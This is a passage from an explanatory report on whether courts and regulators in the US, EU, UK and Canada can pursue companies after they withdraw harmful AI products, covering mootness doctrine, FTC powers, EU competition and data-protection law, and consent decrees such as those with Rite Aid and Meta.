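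Fikre sued in 2013. Three years later the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. The trial judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, revived the case. The government then submitted a declaration from an official at the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the list, stating that Fikre would not go back on it "based on the currently available information". The trial judge dismissed the case again, the Ninth Circuit revived it again, and in March 2024 all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Fikre.

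A week later, State of Texas and Mayo Pharmacy's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) cited the decision against the federal health department and attached the full opinion. In that opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch accepts that Fikre's past actions may not be enough to put him back on the list. But Fikre alleged that the government had listed him partly for his religion, and he might do similar things in future, such as attending a particular mosque or refusing again to become an informant. The government would then have new information, and its promise would no longer protect him.

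The government also argued that Fikre had been off the list for years and had presumably been mixing with other Muslims without any trouble. Gorsuch replied that a case doesn't become moot just because the defendant stops and then litigates for a few years. He added that guesses about what Fikre had been doing could not replace an assurance about what the government would do, since Fikre might have stayed away from his mosque because he was afraid of going back on the list.

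The Ninth Circuit had objected that the declaration didn't disclose why the government had put Fikre on the list. Without knowing the reason, a judge can't tell whether the listing is likely to happen again or whether the government has changed anything that matters. The law requires a defendant to prove that the conduct won't recur, and a promise not to repeat it doesn't prove that, especially when the defendant hasn't said what the conduct was.

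The Supreme Court did not require an explanation, however. Gorsuch wrote that an admission of wrongdoing may help a defendant, but only because of what it shows about future conduct. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government does not automatically have to disclose classified information to show that a case is moot. Solicitor General Prelogar (2024) had told the Court in a letter in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* that the government would show some secret material in No Fly List cases to the judge, but not to the plaintiff's lawyers, even those with security clearance.

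### How far this pushes an AI company to explain itself

When an AI company announces that it has blocked the prompts people reported, it makes much the same promise as the government did. The announcement doesn't cover the new prompts people will soon think of. To satisfy a judge, the company would do well to show why the old prompts worked and why its fix also covers prompts nobody has tried yet. That means disclosing at least a good part of the root cause.

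But this applies mainly to a company that wants to keep the product or bring it back. A company willing to give up the product for good can make a binding promise, as Nike did, without explaining what went wrong. A company can also ask the judge to seal technical evidence as a trade secret. Other developers may then learn only that the case is over, even if the judge and the opposing experts learn exactly what went wrong.

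The exception probably brings out more information by keeping the lawsuit going. The case can then move on to discovery, in which each side may demand the other's documents, as the publishers did with OpenAI's logs. But most of what a company hands over stays between the parties unless it comes up at trial or in a ruling.

### A funding freeze that lasted two days

In August 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result from *Fikre*. Law.co's *National Council of Nonprofits v. OMB* (2026) reports that on 27 January 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sent federal agencies a memorandum telling them to pause grants and loans. Many recipients understood this as a freeze on nearly all federal funding. The next day OMB issued guidance that the pause was "expressly limited" to programmes affected by certain presidential orders.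 A group of nonprofits sued at about the same time, and OMB rescinded the memorandum on 29 January.

The White House press secretary then posted that this was "NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze". The trial judge held that the case was not moot, relying on the post and on evidence that some recipients were still not getting their money. In February 2025 she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case.

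The D.C. Circuit (2026) vacated the lower court's order because the case was likely moot. It called the timing of the guidance "pivotal". The nonprofits had sued shortly after noon and had a copy of the guidance by about 1:30 p.m., so OMB could not have written it in response to them. Because OMB had disowned a blanket freeze before it knew of any lawsuit, the judges saw little reason to suspect that it had rescinded the memorandum to end the case and bring the freeze back later. They also doubted that the voluntary cessation exception applied, since in their circuit it doesn't apply automatically when nothing suggests that the defendant is manipulating the court's jurisdiction. If it did apply, they thought OMB had probably met its requirements.

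The nonprofits' complaint also counted against them, because they had challenged only the memorandum and asked only for future relief. In *New York v. Trump* (2026), another appeals court upheld an injunction against the same memorandum. The plaintiffs there had also challenged funding freezes by individual agencies, and the trial judge had found that the memorandum's effects continued after OMB rescinded it. The D.C. Circuit's order of the same day in *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget* (2026) delays the effect of the Washington ruling until seven days after the court has dealt with any request for a rehearing.

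The Washington judges' reasoning favours AI companies that withdraw a product quickly. Journalists usually contact a company before lawyers do, so its first statement that it never wanted the harmful outputs will often predate any lawsuit. But such a statement is weaker evidence of what an AI system will do than of what a budget office will do. OMB can avoid a second blanket freeze by not ordering one, whereas a company can sincerely want its image generator to refuse fake disasters and still release one that draws them. This is what happened to Google, if its account of its own policies is right. A judge who asks whether the failure will recur therefore needs evidence about the system as well as the managers' intentions.

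### Money, quick orders and settlements

Withdrawing a product doesn't undo an injury it has already caused, so a claim for damages survives. Justice John Paul Stevens took the same view of civil penalties in *Laidlaw*, reasoning that a polluter becomes liable on the day it breaks its permit and that later compliance doesn't remove that liability. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a claim for nominal damages, which may be a single dollar, can allow a case to continue after the defendant has dropped the disputed policy. A careful lawyer will therefore ask for money as well as an injunction wherever the law allows it, though this helps only people who know they were harmed.

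A preliminary injunction is much harder to get after a withdrawal. The plaintiff must show that she will probably win and that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the trial. Showing that she will probably win now includes showing that the court probably has jurisdiction, so a defendant who has stopped can defeat the request without proving that the case is certainly moot.

The Illinois lawsuits against Clearview AI are an example. The company copied billions of photos from websites and built a search engine for faces, which it sold mainly to police forces. A 2008 Illinois law generally requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces, and lets people sue for fixed sums if a company doesn't. Residents sued Clearview in federal court in early 2020, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued it in a state court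 in Chicago that May.

The same month, Clearview told the federal court that it was cancelling the accounts of all private customers and of everyone in Illinois, including the police, and that it was trying to stop collecting photos from the state. These changes made it hard to argue that the residents needed immediate protection. In 2021 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman refused them a preliminary injunction, though their claims for money were unaffected.

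In the state court, Clearview argued that its changes had made the ACLU's request for an injunction moot. State courts apply their own mootness rules, not Article III. In August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson let the case go ahead.

Both cases then settled. The ACLU's case ended in May 2022 with a consent decree that permanently barred Clearview from offering its database to most private companies in the United States and barred it from offering the database to police in Illinois for five years. In March 2025 Coleman approved a settlement in the federal case that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company's value. The stake was then estimated at about $52 million. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing in either case.

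The settlement was valuable to the ACLU because Clearview can't reverse a court order, whereas it could have reversed its voluntary changes at any time. But as Ginsburg noted in *Laidlaw*, a court has no licence to continue a case after the parties settle. Neither judge decided whether Clearview had broken the Illinois law, and neither published an account of how well its block on Illinois photos worked. Canadian regulators, by contrast, published findings about Clearview after it had left their market.

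### One feature, withdrawn in three ways

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot reads its answers aloud in the voice of anyone whose recording a user uploads. A radio presenter hears her voice promoting a betting site. She sues the company in federal court under a state law that protects people's voices, and asks only for an injunction. The company acts a month later.

If the company only switches the feature off with a setting, the case will almost certainly continue, because the company could restore the feature in an afternoon, just as Mesquite could restore the phrase it had removed from its ordinance. Sworn statements that nobody plans to restore the feature would probably not make the case moot, but they might convince the judge that the presenter doesn't need an injunction, as in *W. T. Grant*.

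Suppose instead that the company keeps the feature and retrains the model to refuse any voice whose owner hasn't consented, so that the argument is about engineering. Adding the presenter to a list of blocked voices would be this company's version of "currently available information", since the next recording of her may be different enough to get past the block. Passing a thousand tests wouldn't settle the matter either. The company would do better to explain how the old model came to accept her voice, what it changed in training, and how the new model performs against people trying to fool it. Of the three ways to withdraw the feature, this one puts the most pressure on the company to disclose the root cause.

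A company that deletes its model can build another if it still has the training data, the code and the engineers, much as Laidlaw could perhaps have reopened a plant for which it still had a permit. Some judges might nevertheless accept the deletion alone as proof that the conduct won't resume. If the company also makes an irrevocable promise like Nike's, broad enough to cover any later product that imitates voices without consent, the case is probably moot.

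The company can't delete the model during a lawsuit without the presenter's agreement or the judge's permission, though, because it has a duty to preserve evidence. Her lawyers could insist that their experts test the model first. If she had also asked for damages, her case would go on no matter how the company had withdrawn the feature.

### What the exception can't do

Article III limits federal courts, not agencies. An agency investigating under its own powers doesn't need a live dispute between two parties, so it can continue after a company withdraws a product. But it can lose if it goes to court over conduct that has ended, as the Federal Trade Commission did in *FTC v. Shire*. Foreign courts, such as the Dutch court that ruled on Grok, also have their own rules.

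Even in the federal courts, the exception only keeps a case open. After the *Fikre* decision, another appeals court revived a former airman's claims about the No Fly List in August 2025, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*. Fikre went back to the trial court, where the government argued again that his case was moot. The judge rejected that argument in June 2025 and let him pursue his claims about his own listing, now with a request for damages. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* still lists the case as ongoing, with a docket last updated in June 2026, and no court has found out why he was on the list in the thirteen years since he sued.

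## Whether a regulator may pursue conduct that has ended

What a regulator may do about conduct that has ended depends on the statute it enforces, and sometimes on the tense of a verb in that statute. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has two main ways to bring a case, and Congress wrote them in different tenses.

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers a company that "has been or is using" unfair methods. The FTC issues a complaint, and an administrative law judge inside the agency holds a hearing much like a trial. If the FTC concludes that the company broke the law, it issues a written report and an order to stop, which the company can challenge in a federal appeals court. The process is slow, and the order carries no fine. The FTC can generally seek a penalty only if the company later disobeys the order.

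Congress added Section 13(b) in 1973 so that the FTC could get a quick injunction from a federal court while its slower administrative case went on. It applies when the FTC has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Over the next decade or so, several appeals courts let the FTC use Section 13(b) without bringing an administrative case, and recover money for consumers. By the 1980s, Section 13(b) was becoming the agency's preferred route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?* (2018).

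### Forty-three filings and a five-year gap

A case about an antibiotic showed the limits of Section 13(b). Smith (2019), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma, Inc*, sets out the facts as the FTC alleged them, because the company had asked the court to dismiss the case before any trial. ViroPharma sold Vancocin capsules, which treat a dangerous gut infection. US sales grew from $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million in 2011, and the capsules were the company's only source of net revenue until 2009. No patent protected them, but cheaper copies stayed off the market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of generic versions run expensive studies on patients.

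In 2006 the FDA began telling the generic makers that they could rely on a laboratory test of how the capsules dissolve. ViroPharma's consultant had warned the company that it couldn't win the argument against such tests without clinical data. ViroPharma still made 43 filings to the FDA and started three court proceedings between March 2006 and April 2012. One of the filings was a citizen petition, which at the time automatically suspended approval of generic drugs. On 9 April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition as lacking merit and approved three generics. Within three months ViroPharma had lost almost 70% of its unit sales.

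The drug company Shire bought ViroPharma in 2014 and disposed of Vancocin that year. The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years after the last filing, and asked for an injunction and money under Section 13(b).

The FTC accepted that no violation was under way. It argued that a company is "about to violate" the law if it has done so before and is reasonably likely to do it again. It took this test from *W. T. Grant*, a 1953 case about a man who sat on the boards of competing companies. The FTC pointed out that Shire still sold branded drugs and therefore had the motive and the opportunity to obstruct generics again.

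The trial judge dismissed the case, and in February 2019 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the dismissal. Chief Judge Smith wrote that "about to violate" requires more than a violation in the distant past and a vague chance of another. Judges use the *W. T. Grant* test to decide whether to grant an injunction, whereas Section 13(b) determines whether the FTC may sue at all. The FTC objected that this made it harder to bring a case than to win one. Smith saw no contradiction in applying Section 13(b) at the start of a case and *W. T. Grant* at the end.

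The decision is narrow, because Smith left the exact meaning of "about to violate" for another case. At a hearing, the FTC had described a second Shire drug, Cinryze, as a blockbuster as important as Vancocin, but it left this out of its complaint, so the appeals court declined to consider whether it would have been enough. The FTC would have a much stronger case than it had in *Shire* if it had an email about plans to relaunch a product.

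### The FTC's warning and the court's reply

The FTC told the court it thought companies would stop the conduct as soon as they "got wind" of an investigation, and so become immune from suit in federal court unless the FTC could prove that a new violation was imminent. Smith answered that the FTC could still use Section 5 for past violations, and could go to court for an injunction if the company seemed about to start again while that case was running.

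This is a fair reading of the statute, but the FTC had a point about timing. Someone seeking an injunction over an AI feature can sue on launch day, and if the company then stops, the voluntary cessation exception puts the burden on the company. The FTC normally investigates before it sues, and a company usually learns about the investigation from the first demand for documents. If the company stops then, before any suit, *Shire* requires the FTC to show that the company is about to resume.

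Meta's tagging tool lasted three days. If FTC staff had thought it unfair to let strangers generate pictures of people who hadn't opted out, they could hardly have finished an investigation before Meta dropped the tool. A suit in the Third Circuit a week later would have required specific evidence that the tool was coming back, but a Section 5 complaint would not have.

Section 5 is arguably the better route anyway for learning what went wrong. Most FTC cases of either kind settle, but a Section 5 case that the FTC wins ends with the FTC's own written findings. The FTC never started one against Shire, however. Smith remarked that it was unclear why, since the agency generally ran an administrative case alongside a request for a preliminary injunction. After *Shire*, the public had the FDA's view that the petition lacked merit, but no ruling on whether ViroPharma had abused the petition process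 to protect a monopoly.

### Whether other courts follow *Shire*

Appeals courts disagree about whether the FTC may sue over past conduct that is merely likely to recur. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, described a split between the Third Circuit and the Ninth and Tenth, which cover most of the western states and had allowed such suits. The split may be narrower than that because, as Smith pointed out, neither western court had interpreted the words "about to violate", and the FTC lost the Ninth Circuit case because the seller had stopped for good. The FTC can usually choose where to sue a company that does business nationwide, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit.

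The Eleventh Circuit didn't need to take a side, because Corpay, the fuel-card company in that case, had not really stopped. Corpay argued that the FTC's evidence of unfair late fees was stale because it had changed its online payment system in 2018, the year before the FTC sued. But the change did not cover payments by post or telephone, and when the FTC surveyed customers in 2020, it found that 37.9% had been wrongly charged late fees. The judges upheld the ruling against Corpay. A company that puts an image generator behind a paywall would face a similar problem, since its paying customers can still produce the same images.

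A judge in Washington, James Boasberg, has gone further than the Third Circuit. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta for monopolising social networking. Part of its case was that Meta had denied rival apps access to its interfaces. Boasberg dismissed that part in 2021 because Meta had lifted the restrictions in 2018. After a trial over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, he ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, and that it had failed to do so (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025).

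*Shire* concerned what the FTC must allege when it files a suit. Boasberg's reading requires the FTC to prove the same thing years later. If that reading prevails, a company might defeat an FTC suit by withdrawing a product after the suit began, unless the FTC could prove that the company was about to bring it back. Under the voluntary cessation exception, the company has to prove that it will not bring the product back.

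The FTC appealed. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), it argued that no other court had required it to prove that a violation existed at the time of the decision. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported it in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026). They argue that a ruling on liability is useful even if there is nothing left to forbid, because it tells other companies what the law allows. They also think that Boasberg's approach rewards delay, because defendants hold most of the evidence and could choose when to hand over their last data. For example, a defendant could update its market share figures before trial only if they had fallen.

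The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) takes Meta's side, arguing that an injunction exists to stop a violation and that judges can already deal with delay through measures such as strict schedules and preliminary orders. Its most awkward point for the FTC is that the agency once asked Congress to change the law, which makes it hard to argue now that the change was unnecessary. In April 2021 the FTC complained to Congress that courts wouldn't let it seek injunctions over conduct that was no longer occurring, and it asked for the words "has violated" to fix this. The House passed a bill that inserted them, but the bill died in the Senate.

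According to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), the FTC was still pressing its appeal in October. Congress is also considering the question again. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026) would insert "has violated" into Section 13(b), as would a House bill introduced on 30 July. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

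### What *AMG* did to money remedies

For about four decades, courts let the FTC use Section 13(b) to recover money as well as to stop misconduct. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, involving a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the power to seek an injunction doesn't include the power to seek refunds. They too relied on the statute's verb tense, noting that Congress had not written "has violated".

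According to a press release from Sen. Luján's office, the FTC returned more than $11 billion to consumers between 2016 and 2020, but only $2 billion since *AMG*. The release promotes the Senate bill that would reverse the decision, and a few very large cases can distort such totals, but the amount clearly fell. The trial court in the Corpay case refused the FTC's request for $550 million because of *AMG*, according to GALA's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing*. The court had also refused to drop or pause the case so that the FTC could start again in an administrative proceeding, where it could still have recovered money for customers.

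Section 19, the remaining way for the FTC to get money, is slow. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win its Section 5 case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency generally must begin within three years of the violation.

This leaves the FTC with little incentive to pursue an AI product that a company has already withdrawn. The agency may well be unable to sue in court, and if it can, it won't recover money there. If it spends years on a Section 5 case, it will mainly get an order against conduct the company has already stopped, along with the findings. An agency that measures success in refunds and injunctions will see little value in the findings alone.

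### Legitimate interest in EU competition law

The European Commission faced the *Shire* argument in 1983. GVL, a German society that collected royalties for performers, had refused to manage the rights of foreign artists who did not live in Germany. It changed its policy in November 1980, and almost a year later the Commission decided that GVL had abused its dominant position until the change. GVL objected that the regulation in force only let the Commission order companies to end an infringement, and this one had already ended.

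In *GVL v Commission*, the European Court of Justice held that a power to order an end to an infringement must include a power to find that there was one. The Commission only needed a legitimate interest in making the finding. The court held that it had one because there was a real danger that GVL would resume its old policy if nobody expressly confirmed that it had to stop.

The EU later wrote this into law. Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may find that a company committed an infringement in the past if it has "a legitimate interest in doing so", but it must give its reasons. In 2005 an EU court annulled the part of a decision on vitamin cartels that concerned two Japanese companies, which the Commission could no longer fine because too much time had passed. The court held that the Commission could still make findings against them, but that it had never considered whether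 it had a legitimate interest in doing so.

The risk that GVL would resume its policy is similar to what allows an American court to continue hearing a case after the conduct has ended. But the Commission assesses that risk first, and judges only review its assessment. The Commission can also fine a company for an infringement that has ended, normally within five years of its end, and a decision to do so necessarily includes a finding of infringement.

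The European Commission often rejects complaints because it has more important cases, but it can't reject one just because the conduct has stopped. French courier companies complained that the post office, La Poste, was subsidising its own express delivery business, and the Commission dropped the matter because the practice had ended. In *Ufex v Commission* (1999), the Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have checked whether the effects on competition persisted and how serious the infringement had been. If a similar rule applied to AI, a regulator would have to consider the images still in circulation before closing a case about an image generator.

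The DSA, which applies to AI features on the largest platforms, has no sentence like the one in Article 7. It requires a decision when the Commission finds that a platform "does not comply", so a company that had removed a feature could try the *Shire* argument again. The argument would probably fail, because the DSA gives the Commission five years to impose a fine and, for a continuing infringement, counts them from the day the infringement ends. That rule would make little sense if the Commission could punish only infringements that are still going on.

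### A bank employee in Hesse

EU data protection law more clearly separates the duty to investigate from the duty to sanction. The main case is *Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, had her confirm in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, and reported the incident to Hesse's data protection commissioner. It didn't tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. The commissioner took no action against the bank. The customer sued, arguing that the commissioner should have fined the bank.

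The Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to impose a fine or any other corrective measure after establishing a breach if none is appropriate, necessary or proportionate. Exceptionally, it may take no corrective measure if the company, as soon as it learned of the breach, ended it and made sure it would not happen again. The complainant has no right to demand a fine.

This judgment concerns what an authority may do after it has established a breach, so it gives little support to a company that argues an investigation should end because it has withdrawn its AI product. The judges also repeated that an authority must examine complaints with all due diligence. An authority can't know whether a company has made a repetition unlikely unless it knows what happened the first time. When an employee has looked at records out of curiosity, finding that out takes an access log and an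 interview. With an image generator, it may take the test results and the old filter settings, so a press release about stronger guardrails would not be enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires authorities to investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate", which gives a busy authority some discretion. But the complainant can challenge the outcome in court, so the authority must at least be able to defend how far it went. It can also issue a reprimand when processing operations "have infringed" the law. This sanction suits a breach that has ended, and it puts a finding on record without a fine.

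### Britain and Canada

Britain's Online Safety Act covers both past and ongoing failures. Ofcom can issue a provisional notice about a provider that "has failed, or is failing" to meet a duty, and its final decision can also rest on a past failure. Ofcom may then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, even if the company has nothing left to fix. The Act also requires Ofcom to publish who broke the rules and how, apart from confidential details. A company that withdraws a feature as soon as Ofcom contacts it may receive a smaller fine, but it is not immune from penalties.

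Canada's federal privacy commissioner has far weaker sanctions. The commissioner can compel witnesses and documents during an investigation, but afterwards can only recommend changes, not order them or fine the company. A complainant who wants an order or damages has to go to the Federal Court. The commissioner must still investigate most complaints and report the findings, and may publish the report if that is in the public interest.

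The Canadian commissioner's weak sanctions may make it easier to finish a case after a withdrawal, because the office has no fine or order to weigh against the effort of continuing. The commissioner can still find that a company broke the law after it has put things right, a standard outcome called "well-founded and resolved". But the commissioner may also discontinue an investigation if the company has given a "fair and reasonable response" to the complaint, and a prompt withdrawal could count as one. Both Ofcom and the Canadian commissioner used their powers on Grok in 2026.

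### The powers side by side

| Regulator and law | Power to continue after the conduct ends | Power to publish a finding | Power to sanction | Duty to do any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC in court, Section 13(b) | Only if a new violation is about to happen (Third Circuit) or, in some other circuits, is likely to | Only through the judge's ruling | Injunction, but no money since *AMG* | None |
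| FTC's own proceedings, Section 5 | Yes | Yes, in a written report | Order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it | None to open a case, but findings if it wins one |
| European Commission, competition law | Yes, if it has a legitimate interest or can still impose a fine | Yes | Fine of up to 10% of turnover | Must consider complaints and give reasons for rejecting them, and must publish its decisions |
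| European Commission, DSA | Probably | Yes | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | None to open a case, but must publish its decisions |
| EU data protection authorities, GDPR | Yes | Depends on national law | Reprimand, order or fine | Must investigate complaints as far as appropriate, but need not sanction |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Yes | Yes | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | None to open a case, but must publish the details of a final decision |
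| Canadian privacy commissioner | Yes | Yes, if in the public interest | None | Must investigate most complaints and report, unless it discontinues |

Section 13(b) is the only law in the table that can bar a case entirely because the conduct has stopped, and even then the FTC can proceed under Section 5. The other regulators stop mainly because they choose to. US courts will rarely review that choice, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that refusing to enforce the law is normally left to the agency's discretion.

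Regulators have good reason to be selective about which cases they pursue. When deciding whether to investigate, Ofcom considers the risk of harm, the strategic significance of a case and the resources it would take, according to its enforcement guidance. A withdrawn product poses little risk once the harm has stopped, and investigating it may take as many resources as investigating a product still on sale, or more if the company has dismantled it. The decision then depends on whether Ofcom's staff think the findings would be useful for other products.

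The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states for a 2024 report on the GDPR in practice. Many said their offices were so understaffed that complaints took up the time they would have liked to spend on investigations of their own. In such an office, what happens after a company withdraws a product may depend on whether anyone has complained. A person who finds her face in a generated picture and complains to a European data protection authority or the Canadian commissioner is usually entitled to have the complaint examined, even if the tool is gone. If she writes to the FTC or Ofcom, her letter may help persuade staff to open a case, but they aren't required to open one.

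## What consent decrees and commitments put on the record

Regulators usually settle the cases they open. A settlement can cover a product that the company has already withdrawn, and the agency often publishes a long account of what went wrong. But that account is normally an accusation that no judge has tested and the company hasn't accepted, so readers have to decide how much of it to believe.

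### The parts of a decree

*United States v. Meta*, a 2022 case about housing ads on Facebook, ended in a typical settlement. The Justice Department filed the signed agreement on the same day as its complaint, which set out the facts as the department saw them and the law it thought Meta had broken. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies "any and all wrongdoing", and both sides agree that the document is neither an admission nor a finding of liability. The judge heard no testimony and, in approving the deal, found only that the parties had negotiated in good faith and that the terms were fair, reasonable and in the public interest.

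The conduct terms tell the company what to stop, change or build. They are also a clue to the cause, because an agency that orders a company to test a system's accuracy presumably thinks the company never tested it. Other terms cover who monitors the company, how long the settlement lasts and what happens after a breach. In Meta's case, the government had to send written notice and allow at least 60 days of talks before it could ask the judge for a remedy. A company that breaks one of the FTC's own consent orders risks a civil penalty, now more than $50,000 per violation.

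In return, the government gives up its claims, so it can't come back later to prove what it alleged.

| Part | Can the public read it? | What it is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Yes, apart from trade secrets | Allegations, even where they are very specific |
| No-admission clause | Yes | None, since companies sign one whether or not the allegations are true |
| Conduct terms | Yes | Reliable on what the company must do, and only a hint about the cause |
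| Monitoring reports | Sometimes | Real measurements, but usually of the new system and often from the company's own data |
| Duration and penalties for breach | Yes | Reliable until the settlement expires or someone changes it |
| Documents behind the complaint | Rarely | Potentially the best evidence, but outsiders can't check it |

### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020, the American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. It switched the system off while the news agency Reuters was reporting on it. The FTC filed its complaint and a proposed settlement more than three years later, in December 2023.

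The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid is unusually informative. It says that employees enrolled suspects in a watchlist by uploading their photos, and the system alerted staff phones when a customer's face seemed to match. Many of the photos were blurry security camera stills or phone snapshots, but managers still told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". In one five-day period, a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area.

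The FTC also alleged management decisions that could explain these errors. Rite Aid bought its first system from a vendor that refused to vouch for its accuracy, and didn't ask whether anyone had tested it. Rite Aid had rules on photo quality but ignored them. After it switched to a system that let employees report bad matches, it required them to do so but didn't check that they did, according to the FTC's press release. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Another retailer could learn a lot from these allegations without seeing any code. For example, it could search its own records for any photo that triggers alerts in several distant cities in the same week.

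The complaint doesn't contain enough information to calculate the system's error rate. The Bronx photo accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts over several months, so there must have been more than 20,000 alerts in that time. The FTC alleged thousands of false matches over the life of the system. But Rite Aid didn't keep accurate records of what happened after an alert, so even an investigator with full access couldn't have calculated the rate.

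Zahn (2023) reported for ABC News, in *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*, that Rite Aid settled but said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. The company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped before the FTC started investigating. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. Both descriptions could be true of a chain with more than 2,000 stores, but the system ran for eight years, so a judge would have had to examine more closely whether it was a pilot.

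The FTC sued Rite Aid in Pennsylvania, where *Shire* limits the agency's suits over conduct that has ended. Rite Aid had abandoned facial recognition three years earlier, so it had a plausible defence to that part of the case, but the FTC also accused it of neglecting a 2010 data security order. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and didn't fight the suit. If it had, the court might have dismissed at least part of the case before hearing any evidence. Instead, the public got a detailed account of the failure.

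The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photos and any models built from them, which removes evidence, as Everalbum's deletion did. If Rite Aid ever used another automated biometric system, it would have to test it first, tell people when it acted against them because of a match, and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. The order also required outside assessments of the company's information security, but not of its facial recognition. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left, so the complaint is the only part of the case that is still useful.

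### iTutorGroup's age limits

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued it for programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. About 200 qualified applicants had lost out, the EEOC alleged, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

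One of them, Wendy Pincus, had found the problem herself. The EEOC's complaint said that the company rejected her when she applied with her real date of birth, and offered her an interview when she submitted the same application with a more recent one. An applicant can run this test only while the company is still accepting applications.

iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by the time a judge issued the consent decree in September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The EEOC didn't drop the case, and the decree provided $365,000 for the rejected applicants (EEOC, 2025), or about $1,800 each if there were 200 of them. If the company resumes hiring in the United States, it may not ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, and it must train its staff and invite the people it rejected in March and April 2020 to apply again. The decree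 lasts five years, or three years from when the company resumes recruiting, according to AI Law Wiki's *ITutorGroup EEOC Settlement*.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the EEOC's first workplace AI settlement, though the software as alleged was just a rule with two numbers. The alleged fault is so simple that readers of the complaint can understand it completely. If the software had instead learned from years of hiring data to prefer younger applicants, a complaint this short would have explained very little. Readers still don't know who chose the numbers or why, or even whether the rule existed. iTutorGroup denied all the allegations, and the opening lines of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) describe the people it would compensate as "allegedly" affected.

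### Meta's housing ads

The Meta settlement came nearly six years after ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from African Americans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development began a case in 2018 and brought a formal charge in 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge, so the case went to the Justice Department.

Besides the options that ProPublica had exposed, the complaint covered Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the algorithm that decided which of an advertiser's targeted users would see an ad. The government alleged that both relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. The housing department had determined that there was reasonable cause to bring a charge, but it had not issued a ruling after hearing both sides. The U.S. Department of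 Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* nevertheless states that the housing department "found" violations.

Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022, build a new system to correct the delivery of housing ads, and pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty. If Meta and the government couldn't agree on targets for the new system by December 2022, the settlement would lapse and the lawsuit would resume. This gave Meta a strong reason to build something the government's experts would accept. After a short extension, the two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023.

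The targets use a measure called variance. For each ad, the system compares two sets of percentages. One is each group's share of the eligible audience, in which people count for more if they have seen more ads in the past 30 days. The other is the group's share of the impressions, the times that the ad appeared on someone's screen. As Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formula:

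variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

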